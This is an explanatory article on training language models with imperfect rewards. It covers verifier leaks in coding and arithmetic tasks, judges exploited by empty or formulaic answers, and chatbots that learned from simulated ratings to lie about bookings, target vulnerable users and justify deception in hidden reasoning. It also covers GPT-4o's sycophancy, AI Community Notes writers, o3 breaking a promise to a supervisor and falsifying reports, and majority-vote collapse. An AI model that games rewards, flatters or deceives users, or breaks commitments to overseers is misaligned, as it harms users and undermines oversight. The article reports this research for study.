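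A program that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones was not always wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 such cases and found that the program was wrong in 48 percent of them. In the others, the extra tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the task did not allow, required a different convention or ran out of time. The confidence interval for the 48 percent figure is wide, from 36 to 61 percent, because the cases cluster in a few tasks.

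Training did not make the leaks worse. Programs that failed the extra tests made up 14.5 percent of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2 percent in the last. Zhang later ran two other model families for 800 steps and again found no increase, although in one of them an increase of four percentage points could easily have gone undetected.

The untrained models already made the same mistakes. Among programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, the typical wrong output was at least as common before training as after it for 9 of 11 persistent errors. Training kept rewarding these mistakes but did not increase their share of the programs the tests accepted. This makes sense if correct programs pass the original tests nearly every time, because wrong programs that pass then have no advantage over correct ones. The reward goes entirely to suspect programs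 only when a group contains no genuine solution, which happened in about 12 percent of the groups with at least one accepted program.

### Why the results differ

Both studies trained small models for a few hundred steps, so model size and training length do not explain why one set of errors caused collapse and the other had almost no effect. In the arithmetic experiment, the near-miss error took over within about 50 steps.

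A more likely explanation is that the arithmetic errors rewarded the same habit on every problem. A model that sometimes writes "python" only has to write it more often, and each reward for doing so on one problem makes it more likely on the next, so the small updates add up. The leaks in MBPP are specific to each task, so a mistake that passes one task's tests usually earns nothing on another. Even within the task that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 genuinely wrong programs were different. Zhang found no sign of a general trick that the model could have learned.

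The models also differed in how often honest attempts earned the reward. At the start of the arithmetic training, about one honest answer in five did. In the coding study, about half of all programs written during training passed both sets of tests, so honest attempts were already a good way to earn the reward.

The coding study also had less room to detect harm. A perfect verifier raised accuracy on arithmetic by 65 to 77 points, while the better tests raised coding accuracy by only two or three. A loss of 0.75 points, the largest that Zhang's preregistered analysis leaves plausible, would be about a third of that gain. Longer tasks, more capable models and longer training could lead a model to a trick that these runs never reached. In the three-output example, a trick that starts at 0.01 percent is barely noticeable for most of the time it takes to become dominant.

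Natural verifiers can have errors as easy to exploit as the word "python". Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Zhao and colleagues in which a language model judge tended to accept answers that opened like a piece of reasoning. By the end of training, 94 percent of the trained model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". In another study they cite, by Li, Wu and Liu, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted. In both studies, the judge accepted the same output for almost any question.

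In a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi find that how often an error occurs matters less than whether a model can find and reproduce it. They argue that this explains much of the apparent disagreement between researchers who call imperfect verifiers good enough and those who call noisy data destructive. For example, Zhu and Kang built a faulty answer key from a model's own wrong answers. These errors were systematic, but each applied to only one question, and the loss grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10 percent of the key wrong to 9.8 points with all of it wrong. The evidence is narrow, however, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

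### What an audit can predict

Developers can't find the wrong answers that a verifier accepted by studying the training record alone, however detailed it is. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two cases with the same verifier. In one, every accepted answer is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. The model produces the same answers and receives the same rewards in both, so the records are statistically identical. As with the votes of labelling functions, the missing information has to come from another source.

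Zhang obtained some of it before training with a simple audit. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang recorded the share of programs passing the original tests that failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests during training. The correlations in two other model families were 0.81 and 0.70. The audit showed which tasks would produce more undeserved rewards, but not how much those rewards would harm the model. It also required the extra tests, and it would probably miss a trick that the untrained model almost never uses.

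In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the kind of damage as well. They trained models to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. A good explanation cites the features of the request that determined the decision and leaves out the rest. The program had only 124,416 possible inputs, so the team could compute exactly which features mattered and give every explanation a true score between 0 and 1.

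Their audit used prepared explanations of known quality and no trained model. It measured how often a verifier preferred the worse of two explanations, and whether its scores were too high or too low on average. They then used a short trial run to measure how often the verifier gave every output in a group the same score. The team compared the audit with the results of training a model whose starting score was 0.731. Training on the exact score raised this to 0.871 on average.

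- One verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. It preferred the worse explanation 21 percent of the time and tended to score too high. The model learned to cite almost everything, and the verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667.
- Another verifier used an outdated copy of the program with one rule missing. Its scores were often wrong, but it usually ranked explanations correctly. The true score rose to 0.875 in one run and 0.840 in another, about as high as with the exact score.
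- A third verifier checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision. Nearly every output passed, so 137 of 150 training steps taught the model nothing, and the true score ended at 0.714.

The audit was also more reliable than the team's intuition. The language model judge gave scores that were too high at the start of training, and the team informally expected the model being trained to exploit it. But in the audit, the judge mostly ranked explanations correctly, and training against it raised the true score to 0.865.

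The size of the damage was much harder to predict. In the first set of runs, training with the verifier that rewarded citing almost everything led to a final true score 0.218 lower than training on the exact score did. In ten later runs with different software, models and settings, the gap was between 0.017 and 0.096. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several possible reasons for the difference, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, but none explained it.

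## Feedback from users whom the system can sway

The verifiers in the coding and arithmetic experiments stayed the same throughout training, but a conversation can change what people believe, what they want and how closely they check replies. When their ratings are used as a reward, training can favour replies that change the rater as well as replies that suit the rater's existing tastes.

### Selection and labeller influence

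One can tell selection from labeller influence by asking how a similar person whom the system has not affected would rate the same output. If that person would give the same undeserved rating, the cause is selection, because the labeller already misjudged such outputs. If the rating would differ, the cause is labeller influence, because the system has changed how the labeller judges.

Flattery is mostly a form of selection, since many users would enjoy hearing that their weak business plan is brilliant and give the reply a thumbs-up. It becomes labeller influence if weeks of praise lead a user to trust the chatbot and stop checking its answers, so that its later mistakes also get better ratings.

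Now suppose the chatbot tells a user that the county has admitted throwing away the 3,000 ballots. The user believes this and gives a thumbs-up for accuracy, while someone who had read the county's records would give a thumbs-down. This is labeller influence too, although the user still wants accurate answers.

A detector that hides posts is harder to classify, because it can change a story's label without changing anyone's mind. If a platform hides a story because it looks false, few people see it, and the angry replies that would have labelled it never appear. The effect is the same as labeller influence. Even a warning can change the signal. Columbia Journalism Review describes a study of X's Community Notes in which posts with a visible note got fewer retweets and likes.

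In selection, a developer who knows the labeller's error rate for each kind of output can recalculate Youden's index (J) as the mix of outputs changes. But labeller influence changes the error rates themselves, so the developer has to measure them again, using people or records that the system has not affected.

### Predictions that change their own outcomes

The theory of performative prediction covers both selection, which changes the items, and labeller influence, which changes the outcomes attached to them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcome they aim to predict, and what happens when developers keep retraining on the results. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) explains that the general theory lets a deployed model change both items and outcomes, while a narrower version called outcome performativity keeps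 the items fixed.

Suppose a post would normally get 40 angry replies an hour, and a labelling function marks a post as false if it gets more than 30. The platform predicts the number of angry replies and shows the post to fewer people when the prediction is high, which reduces the actual number by half the predicted number. A prediction of 40 therefore leads to 20 replies. After retraining, the prediction is 20, which leads to 30 replies, and the next prediction of 30 leads to 25. The prediction and the outcome eventually both settle at about 26.7.

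Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, because retraining on the data the model produces gives the same model again. They prove that, under certain conditions, retraining reaches a stable point with nearly the lowest possible loss. Without those conditions, retraining may never settle. For example, if each predicted reply prevented a whole reply, the predictions here would alternate between 40 and 0 forever.

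*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) distinguishes stable models from performatively optimal ones. A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data it produces. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that it produces itself, so its loss is never higher than a stable model's and can be lower.

Both definitions concern only how well a model predicts. In the example, the stable prediction is exactly right and therefore also optimal, but the labelling function no longer marks the post as false because 26.7 is below the threshold, even though the post has not changed. Similarly, a chatbot could settle into deceiving users who reliably give it good ratings, and more retraining on those ratings would not correct it.

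### Rewards that the system can change

Standard reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds the person's cognitive state to the model, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change this state, and each state has its own reward function.

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob does not want to see them, so he gives the first one a reward of −100. But it turns him into a believer, and he gives each later one +100, so the total is 0 after two steps and +100 after three. A system that maximises the sum of the rewards Bob gives at each step will therefore always show him conspiracy theories if the interaction lasts more than two steps. Carroll and colleagues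 argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks implicitly have this objective.

The system could instead use Bob's original preferences throughout. It then wouldn't try to interest him in conspiracy theories if he starts out uninterested, but if he starts out as a believer, it would keep him believing even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose preferences count, including these two. Each either rewards influence that people may not want or is so restrictive that in many settings the only acceptable action is to do nothing.

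This is a deeper problem than label noise. Data programming assumes that each item has a true answer, which the labels approximate. That assumption holds for whether a chatbot booked a flight, but it may not hold for whether the chatbot served Bob well, because Bob would judge it differently before and after it swayed him. More accurate ratings from either time would not settle the question.

### An experiment with simulated users

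In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled test of what happens when a chatbot learns from ratings it can influence. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained for safety, and repeated the following cycle until its average rating stopped rising.

1. The chatbot talked with simulated users, played by other language models, which also rated its replies.
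2. The researchers collected the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, as if users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
3. They updated the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a training method that learns from separate good and bad examples rather than from comparisons between two replies.
4. The updated chatbot held the next round of conversations.

The conversations covered four kinds of use, and the team wrote the simulated users so that harmful behaviour could earn good ratings.

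| Setting | What the user rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs or stealing | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Apparent success, since the user cannot see the error | To claim that it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of it |
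| Deciding whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
| Asking about politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The first and last settings are examples of selection, because these users already wanted support or agreement. The other two involve labeller influence. A false claim about a booking changes what the user believes, and one-sided advice changes what the user does, which then affects later ratings.

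Before training, the chatbot behaved well in almost all conversations, except for some about trying something harmful. The bad behaviour appeared within a few training cycles and became more extreme. The researchers had not given the model any examples of manipulation. The behaviour arose through random variation in the model's replies, and training on the ratings reinforced it. The researchers saw similar increases in problematic behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

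### Harm to a small group of users

Most people probably would not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the first setting with two groups of users, only one of which rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot saw a short background description of each user, which could suggest, for example, that the user was easily convinced or made independent decisions. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful replies, the chatbot learned to recognise those users and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even when the descriptions did not mention that these users were gullible.

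An invented example shows why average error rates can miss this.

| Users | Good replies that get a thumbs-up | Harmful replies that get a thumbs-up | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% of users | 90% | 0% | 0.90 |
| 2% of users | 30% | 90% | −0.60 |
| Everyone, if both groups see the same mix of replies | 88.8% | 1.8% | 0.87 |

A developer who measured only the last row would think the ratings were an excellent signal, but the chatbot's input includes the clues about a user. If the chatbot can use them to tell the groups apart, training can improve its replies to the large group and worsen its replies to the small group. Suppose it starts by giving everyone good replies and ends by giving the small group only harmful ones. The average rate of thumbs-ups rises from 88.8 to 90 percent, which looks like a slight improvement.

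Standard tests also missed much of the change in the real experiment. Training often had no effect on the chatbot's scores on published tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). When 2 percent of users rewarded harm, its scores were no different from the original model's.

The researchers also let one trained model reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering. It almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, and it often expressed willingness to deceive users for their own good. A monitor looking for openly malicious reasoning would rarely have found any.

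### What the mitigations changed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into every training cycle. This had little effect on harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75 percent of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on the published tests, so a developer could have underestimated the problem.

The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully, regardless of how the user had rated them. They tried several versions, including one with written principles, one with a five-point harm scale and one that used the removed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every setting.

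In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings. The chatbot instead learned to steer users away from booking, for example by casting doubt on the trip. Users then had less reason to be annoyed about the failed tool, and the judge was less likely to flag the reply. The judge was a second weak labeller with systematic errors, and training favoured replies that both passed the judge and satisfied users.

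The judge did identify and remove much of the harmful behaviour in the conversations about personal problems and politics. The chatbot still learned to behave harmfully, because it trained on the remaining borderline conversations and went beyond the behaviour in them. A filter that makes few mistakes on individual conversations can therefore still fail to stop the trend towards harmful behaviour.

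These results show what training can do when harmful replies earn better ratings, but not how often real users give such ratings. The users were simulated, the models were small even for 2024, and the team describes the third setting, about trying something harmful, as unrealistic. The conversations in these results had only one or two exchanges, and training on longer ones, of up to ten exchanges, was too unstable to increase the harm much further.

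There is some evidence that real people are vulnerable to the same problem. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead outside evaluators, rather than ordinary users, who were judging answers to factual and coding questions. A model usually has no information about such an evaluator, so it has to learn tricks that work on people in general. A user's own messages, however, can reveal which tricks will work on that user.

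### The GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. By Sunday it had seen enough problems to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users can also prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because several things changed at once, the episode does not show how much of the effect came from the clicks alone.

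Thumbs-up clicks also helped to hide the problem. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. The results, which included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, looked good. But a test that relies on the same signal as the reward tends to share its errors. If users like flattery, both will favour a flattering model.

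Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off. The company did not test specifically for sycophancy before releases, and it gave the positive results from users more weight than the testers' doubts. It later called this the wrong decision, and said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

The update looks mainly like selection, since many people already liked the kind of answer it made more common. OpenAI also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory generally did so. Memory could give a model the kind of information about individual users that the chatbot in the simulated experiment used to choose its targets.

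OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people enjoy at first and regret later, but it may not help with labeller influence. Carroll and colleagues show that, under weak conditions, maximising the ratings people give at the time over a long enough period always creates an incentive to influence them. Bob's ratings look worse in the first step and better in every later one. Shortening the period doesn't fully solve the problem, because it can create other incentives to influence people.

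### AI-written Community Notes

In Community Notes, volunteers write notes on misleading X posts and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. If an AI system writes notes and learns from the ratings, the crowd's judgment about misinformation becomes its reward signal.

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed this arrangement. The team included members of X's Community Notes staff. Both people and language models would write notes, but only people would rate them. The proposal also describes how X turns ratings into a decision. Its software estimates each rating as

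overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness score + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

A note therefore gets a high helpfulness score only for support that the raters' viewpoints do not explain. Suppose the overall average is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, 80 percent of them have a viewpoint of +1 and the rest have −1. If the first group gives a slanted note 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1, the note's average rating is 0.74. The slant explains the whole difference from 0.5, so the note's helpfulness score is 0. If everyone gives another note 0.74, that note has the same average but a helpfulness score of 0.24.

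Li and colleagues suggest training a note writer with the help of a model that predicts how different kinds of people would rate a new note. They would calculate the helpfulness score from those predictions and use it as the reward. They warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a system learns to write persuasive but inaccurate notes. They also expect a simple version of this reward to produce bland, uniform notes.

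The scoring method protects against notes that please only one side, but not against a false note that convinces both. Agreement between people who usually disagree looks like strong evidence even when the same polished argument has misled them all. Labelling functions that share an error create the same problem.

X opened the programme to AI writers in September 2025. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that 24 AI accounts wrote 7.4 percent of all proposed notes in the seven months to March 2026. Indicator, an online publication, reported that their share of the notes X displayed rose from 11 percent in December 2025 to about 18 percent in early January. It also reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of visible notes in the first three weeks of May. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* reports that X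 has also tested a feature that lets a volunteer ask for an AI-written first draft.

The largest AI writer belongs to X's own Community Notes team. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 this writer used two language models, one of them specially trained on what people had previously found helpful. This is close to the 2025 proposal, even if the training used a different reward.

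Ratings guide almost every other step as well. One model selects posts that are likely to end up with a helpful note. Another rejects drafts that raters probably would not like. A third monitors incoming ratings and can delete a note after as few as three ratings. Every outside developer has a similar incentive to earn good ratings, because X sets the number of notes an AI account may submit by its hit rate. This is the number of helpful notes minus the number of unhelpful ones, divided by the number of notes with enough ratings or a verdict. A hit rate of 10 percent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 percent allows 500.

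X's writer did well by the standard of ratings. It wrote 41 percent of proposed notes and 52 percent of those that X displayed, while using only 22 percent of the volunteers' ratings. One of its filters compares the images in a post with screenshots of the cited sources, which should catch some factual errors. But the evaluation measured ratings, speed and views, not accuracy, so it cannot show whether the writer's notes became more accurate or only better liked.

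Miller and colleagues point out that the writer has fewer notes with an official "not helpful" verdict partly because it deletes many notes before they get one. They therefore count deleted notes as low quality in their comparison. Counting only official verdicts would underestimate how often the writer failed.

### What raters reward in a note

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) offers some evidence from a field experiment about what volunteers reward. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 volunteers.

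On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among politically neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. Raters more often described the AI notes as neutral and well sourced. Only 13 percent of the AI notes reached the public, compared with 18 percent of the human notes, but the AI notes usually appeared later and had less time to collect ratings. When the researchers used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had a slightly higher average helpfulness score, 0.21 compared with 0.18.

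These figures show that volunteers liked the AI notes, not that the notes were more often correct. Li and Bakker also note that someone may learn something from one note before rating a second, so ratings of two notes on the same post are not always independent.

Ratings can also fail to reward accurate notes, especially on partisan subjects. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a claim that officials had rigged ballot counting against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement disputed it, and both people and AI systems proposed notes, but no note won enough agreement to appear. A study reported in eNCA's *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) found that Community Notes had missed the vast majority of false claims about the 2026 US midterm elections.

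A system that learns from ratings may respond by avoiding such subjects. In the arithmetic experiments, models learned to stop using a format that the verifier rejected, which did little harm because another format worked equally well. But a note writer that avoids contested elections leaves posts about them without a correction. X's writer already skips posts on which it expects no note to succeed. In the largest feed of candidate posts, this filter reduced its coverage of posts with a successful human note from 73 to 56 percent. The filter saves volunteers' time, but the writer gets no new ratings on the posts it skips, so it could keep skipping a kind of post by mistake.

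AI systems may also affect how many people take part. Indicator describes research that found that note requests, contributors, notes and ratings fell in the three months after Grok's launch, though the research does not establish that Grok caused the fall. In June 2026, 42 percent of posts with a helpful note had only AI-written notes. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people were satisfied with the AI note and saw no need to write another. It could also mean that fewer people were willing to write one. If volunteers lose interest, the remaining raters may be less varied, and the signal could get worse even if no rater changes their mind.

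### Learning to follow the grader

A system may learn to work out what its grader, whether a person or a program, will reward and then do that, which is more general than learning particular habits. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They tested for it in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

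Reward-seeking is hard to detect with ordinary tests, because a model that follows the grader and a model that follows its developers behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore gave the model false beliefs according to which the grader's criteria conflicted with the developers' wishes.

1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and training manuals, about what a grader and another party preferred. In one set, the grader rewarded single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership wanted double ones.
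2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on a set with the preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks, without mentioning the preferences, and compared how often each used single quotation marks. A large difference in the direction of the grader's preference indicated reward-seeking.

Without the reversal, the documents would describe only the grader's preference for single quotation marks, and the model might use them because it inferred that users shared that preference.

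To check the method, the team trained separate models to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short coding tasks, the method correctly identified who each model had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, it was less reliable for the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader. The team thinks this model had not learned its role well.

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Choices between two parties other than the grader changed much less. The trend toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets but weaker and mixed on the other two, and the researchers do not know why.

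They then tested a more serious choice. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it could complete the task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

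Believing that the grader wanted honesty made the late version much more honest. Believing that the grader wanted task completion did not make it less honest, since it already broke its promise at the same rate, about 87 percent, before it read any of the documents. In a second test, where the model could falsify a report, the difference was also small early in training and large later.

A model that follows its beliefs about the grader does not have to find an exploitable error by chance before training can reinforce it. The model could infer from the task how the grader might be mistaken and act on this at its first attempt. An audit of the untrained model's outputs, like the one that predicted undeserved rewards in the MBPP coding study, could miss such an error because the untrained model might never have produced it.

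The tested versions of o3 had no safety training and had learned invented facts, so the results do not show how the released model behaves. But Højmark and colleagues also cite signs that newer models represent their graders. In training runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grading awareness in about 5 percent of sampled episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward.

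## Labels computed from the model's own answers

In the cases so far, the label came from something outside the trained system, such as a test suite, a judge or a user. A developer who has none of these can ask the model the same question many times and treat its most common answer as correct. The model supplies both the answers and the labels, so every update to the model also changes the source of the labels. Some models have learned almost as much this way as from an answer key, but others have ended up giving the same answer to every question.

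### How a majority vote becomes a reward

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used majority votes to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics. Each training step had four parts.

1. The model wrote 32 responses to each of 16 problems.
2. A program extracted the final answer from each response and found the commonest one for each problem, ignoring responses it could not read.
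3. Each response that gave the commonest answer got a reward of 1, and the others got 0.
4. The training algorithm made the rewarded responses more likely, and the updated model cast the votes in the next step.

Suppose a model gives 32 answers to a problem, of which 20 are 12, seven are 15 and the rest are other numbers. If the right answer is 12, the rewards match those from an answer key, and the vote has a J of 1 on the problem. If the right answer is 15, the seven correct responses get no reward, 20 of the 25 wrong ones get the full reward, and J is −0.8.

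*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons a majority vote can be wrong. In a small sample, the majority answer may differ by chance from the one the model gives most often, or the answer it gives most often may be wrong. Sampling more responses fixes only the first problem. On a question with two possible answers, a model that is right 60 percent of the time produces a correct majority in 79 percent of votes with 15 responses and about 95 percent of votes with 65. If the model is right only 40 percent of the time, the same increase lowers the share of correct majorities from 21 to about 5 percent. Without outside information, a developer generally can't tell whether a large majority is correct.

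### More agreement without more accuracy

Suppose a model's most common answer is right on seven problems out of ten, and it gives that answer 60 percent of the time. On the other three, its most common answer is wrong, and it gives the right one 20 percent of the time. Its average accuracy is 48 percent. If training makes the model always give its most common answer to each problem, its answers to each problem all agree and its accuracy rises to 70 percent.

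The model could also reach perfect agreement by answering 0 to all ten problems. Its average reward would be the same, but its accuracy would be zero unless 0 was the correct answer to one of them. Zhang, Yao and colleagues warn of this shortcut in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), and Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving the same response to every question is an optimal policy under this reward.

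Majority votes can't reverse such a collapse, because unanimous responses all get the same reward and so teach the model nothing.

### Runs that collapsed

Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems outside those sets. For two of the sets, training on majority votes led to about the same accuracy as training on true answers. For the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy with majority votes peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75 percent of the level that training on true answers eventually reached.

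Accuracy on the test problems then collapsed, just as the model's self-assigned reward jumped and the model moved sharply away from its original version. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with incoherent text and the number 1. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO.

The result was different when the team trained the model on only the 30 problems of a 2024 competition. For nearly every problem, it settled on a single answer, but its accuracy remained high. The team suggests that the model's answers to each problem quickly came to agree, after which it had nothing more to learn from the rewards. A large set keeps supplying new problems, so a shortcut that works on all of them continues to be rewarded.

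*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar collapse on science questions. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model, using the majority answer among 16 responses as the label. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps.

At step 846, one question was how to prepare a sugar solution of a given strength with 100 grams of water. The model correctly calculated 68.4 grams of sugar in its working, but gave 0 as its final answer. Another question was about the maximum speed of a wheel turned against friction. The working contained the right formula, but the final answer was again 0. Both responses got the full reward of 1. The vote counted only final answers, so the model could earn the reward by changing only the last line of its response.

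In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to block this shortcut. They still based the reward on agreement, but stopped training from directly changing the text of the final answer. Their runs did not collapse, and Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.3 percent across nine benchmarks, compared with 43.9 percent after training on true answers. This supports the idea that the shortcut lies in the final answer, but the team also changed how it calculated agreement, so it did not test the block alone.

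In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues, only a model with extra mathematical pretraining improved steadily when trained on majority votes. Such pretraining does not always prevent collapse, because the model that collapsed on DAPO had it too.

### Why wrong votes can still give the right update

Despite the collapses, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, collected earlier results and found that majority-vote training often delivered most of the improvement that training on true answers did. In the six cases where the model did not train on the test questions, it delivered 55 to 100 percent of that improvement.

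Making a model give its majority answers more often can't explain all of this improvement. Wilson and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 134 hard mathematics problems and found that its majority answer was wrong on 66. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, the majority answer became correct on 13 of those 66, about three times the rate that repeated sampling alone would produce. It became wrong on only three of the 68 problems where it had been correct.

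This happens because all questions share the same model parameters. The algorithm adds up the updates from a batch of questions and applies the total. In batches of 64 or more, a question's own update accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's response to that question. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question, and the rest of the batch can outweigh it. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the questions the team compared, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82 percent of those 76.

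The team compared the labels directly by calculating two updates from the same responses, one using majority votes and the other using true answers. They used the cosine to measure how closely the updates' directions matched. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and negative for opposing ones. Two updates from true answers also differ if they come from different questions, so the cosine between two such updates is the benchmark.

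| Model | Two true-answer updates | Majority-vote and true-answer updates | Second comparison, corrected for sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.01 |

The last column estimates how well the directions would match if the number of questions were unlimited. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1. On all five models, the directions computed from majority votes and from true answers pointed the same way.

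### Shrinkage and misdirection

Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into two parts:

majority-vote update = (1 − β) × true-answer update + misdirection

Shrinkage, β, is the share of the true-answer update that is missing from the vote-based update. It mainly slows learning. Misdirection is the part of the vote-based update at right angles to the true-answer update, and it changes what the model learns. If *R* is the length of the misdirection divided by the length of the true-answer update, the cosine between the two updates is (1 − β) ÷ √((1 − β)² + *R*²). After 20 steps of training on Qwen3-4B-Base, β was 0.02 and *R* was 0.24, so the cosine was 0.97 and the angle between the updates was about 14 degrees.

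Wrong labels misdirect training only slightly if they push the model in unrelated directions. Suppose a batch has 300 questions and each contributes 0.2 to a direction that all the correct updates share, for a total of 60. If 100 questions have wrong labels, each adding an error of length 1 in an unrelated direction, the errors mostly cancel. Their sum has a length of about √100, or 10, which is 17 percent of the shared signal. With 25 times as many questions and wrong labels, the signal is 1,500 and the errors add up to about 50, or 3 percent.

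Errors that push in the same direction, a property the team calls error coherence, do not cancel. If each wrong label contributed 0.2 to the same wrong direction, they would add up to 20 in the small batch and 500 in the large one, a third of the signal in each case. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors from majority votes were no more coherent than updates from a random reward.

The team then reversed some of the true labels on responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In one version, they chose which labels to reverse at random. In the other, they used the same rule for every question, marking the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest wrong responses as correct. The table shows the corrected cosine with the true-answer update.

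| Labels reversed | At random | By the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random reversals shrank the update but did not change its direction, although the estimate at 30 percent is too noisy for a confidence interval. The same number of errors produced by the shared rule turned the update away from the true one. This matches the arithmetic experiments, in which a verifier that accepted random wrong answers did much less harm than one that accepted any answer containing "python".

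### Limits of the match

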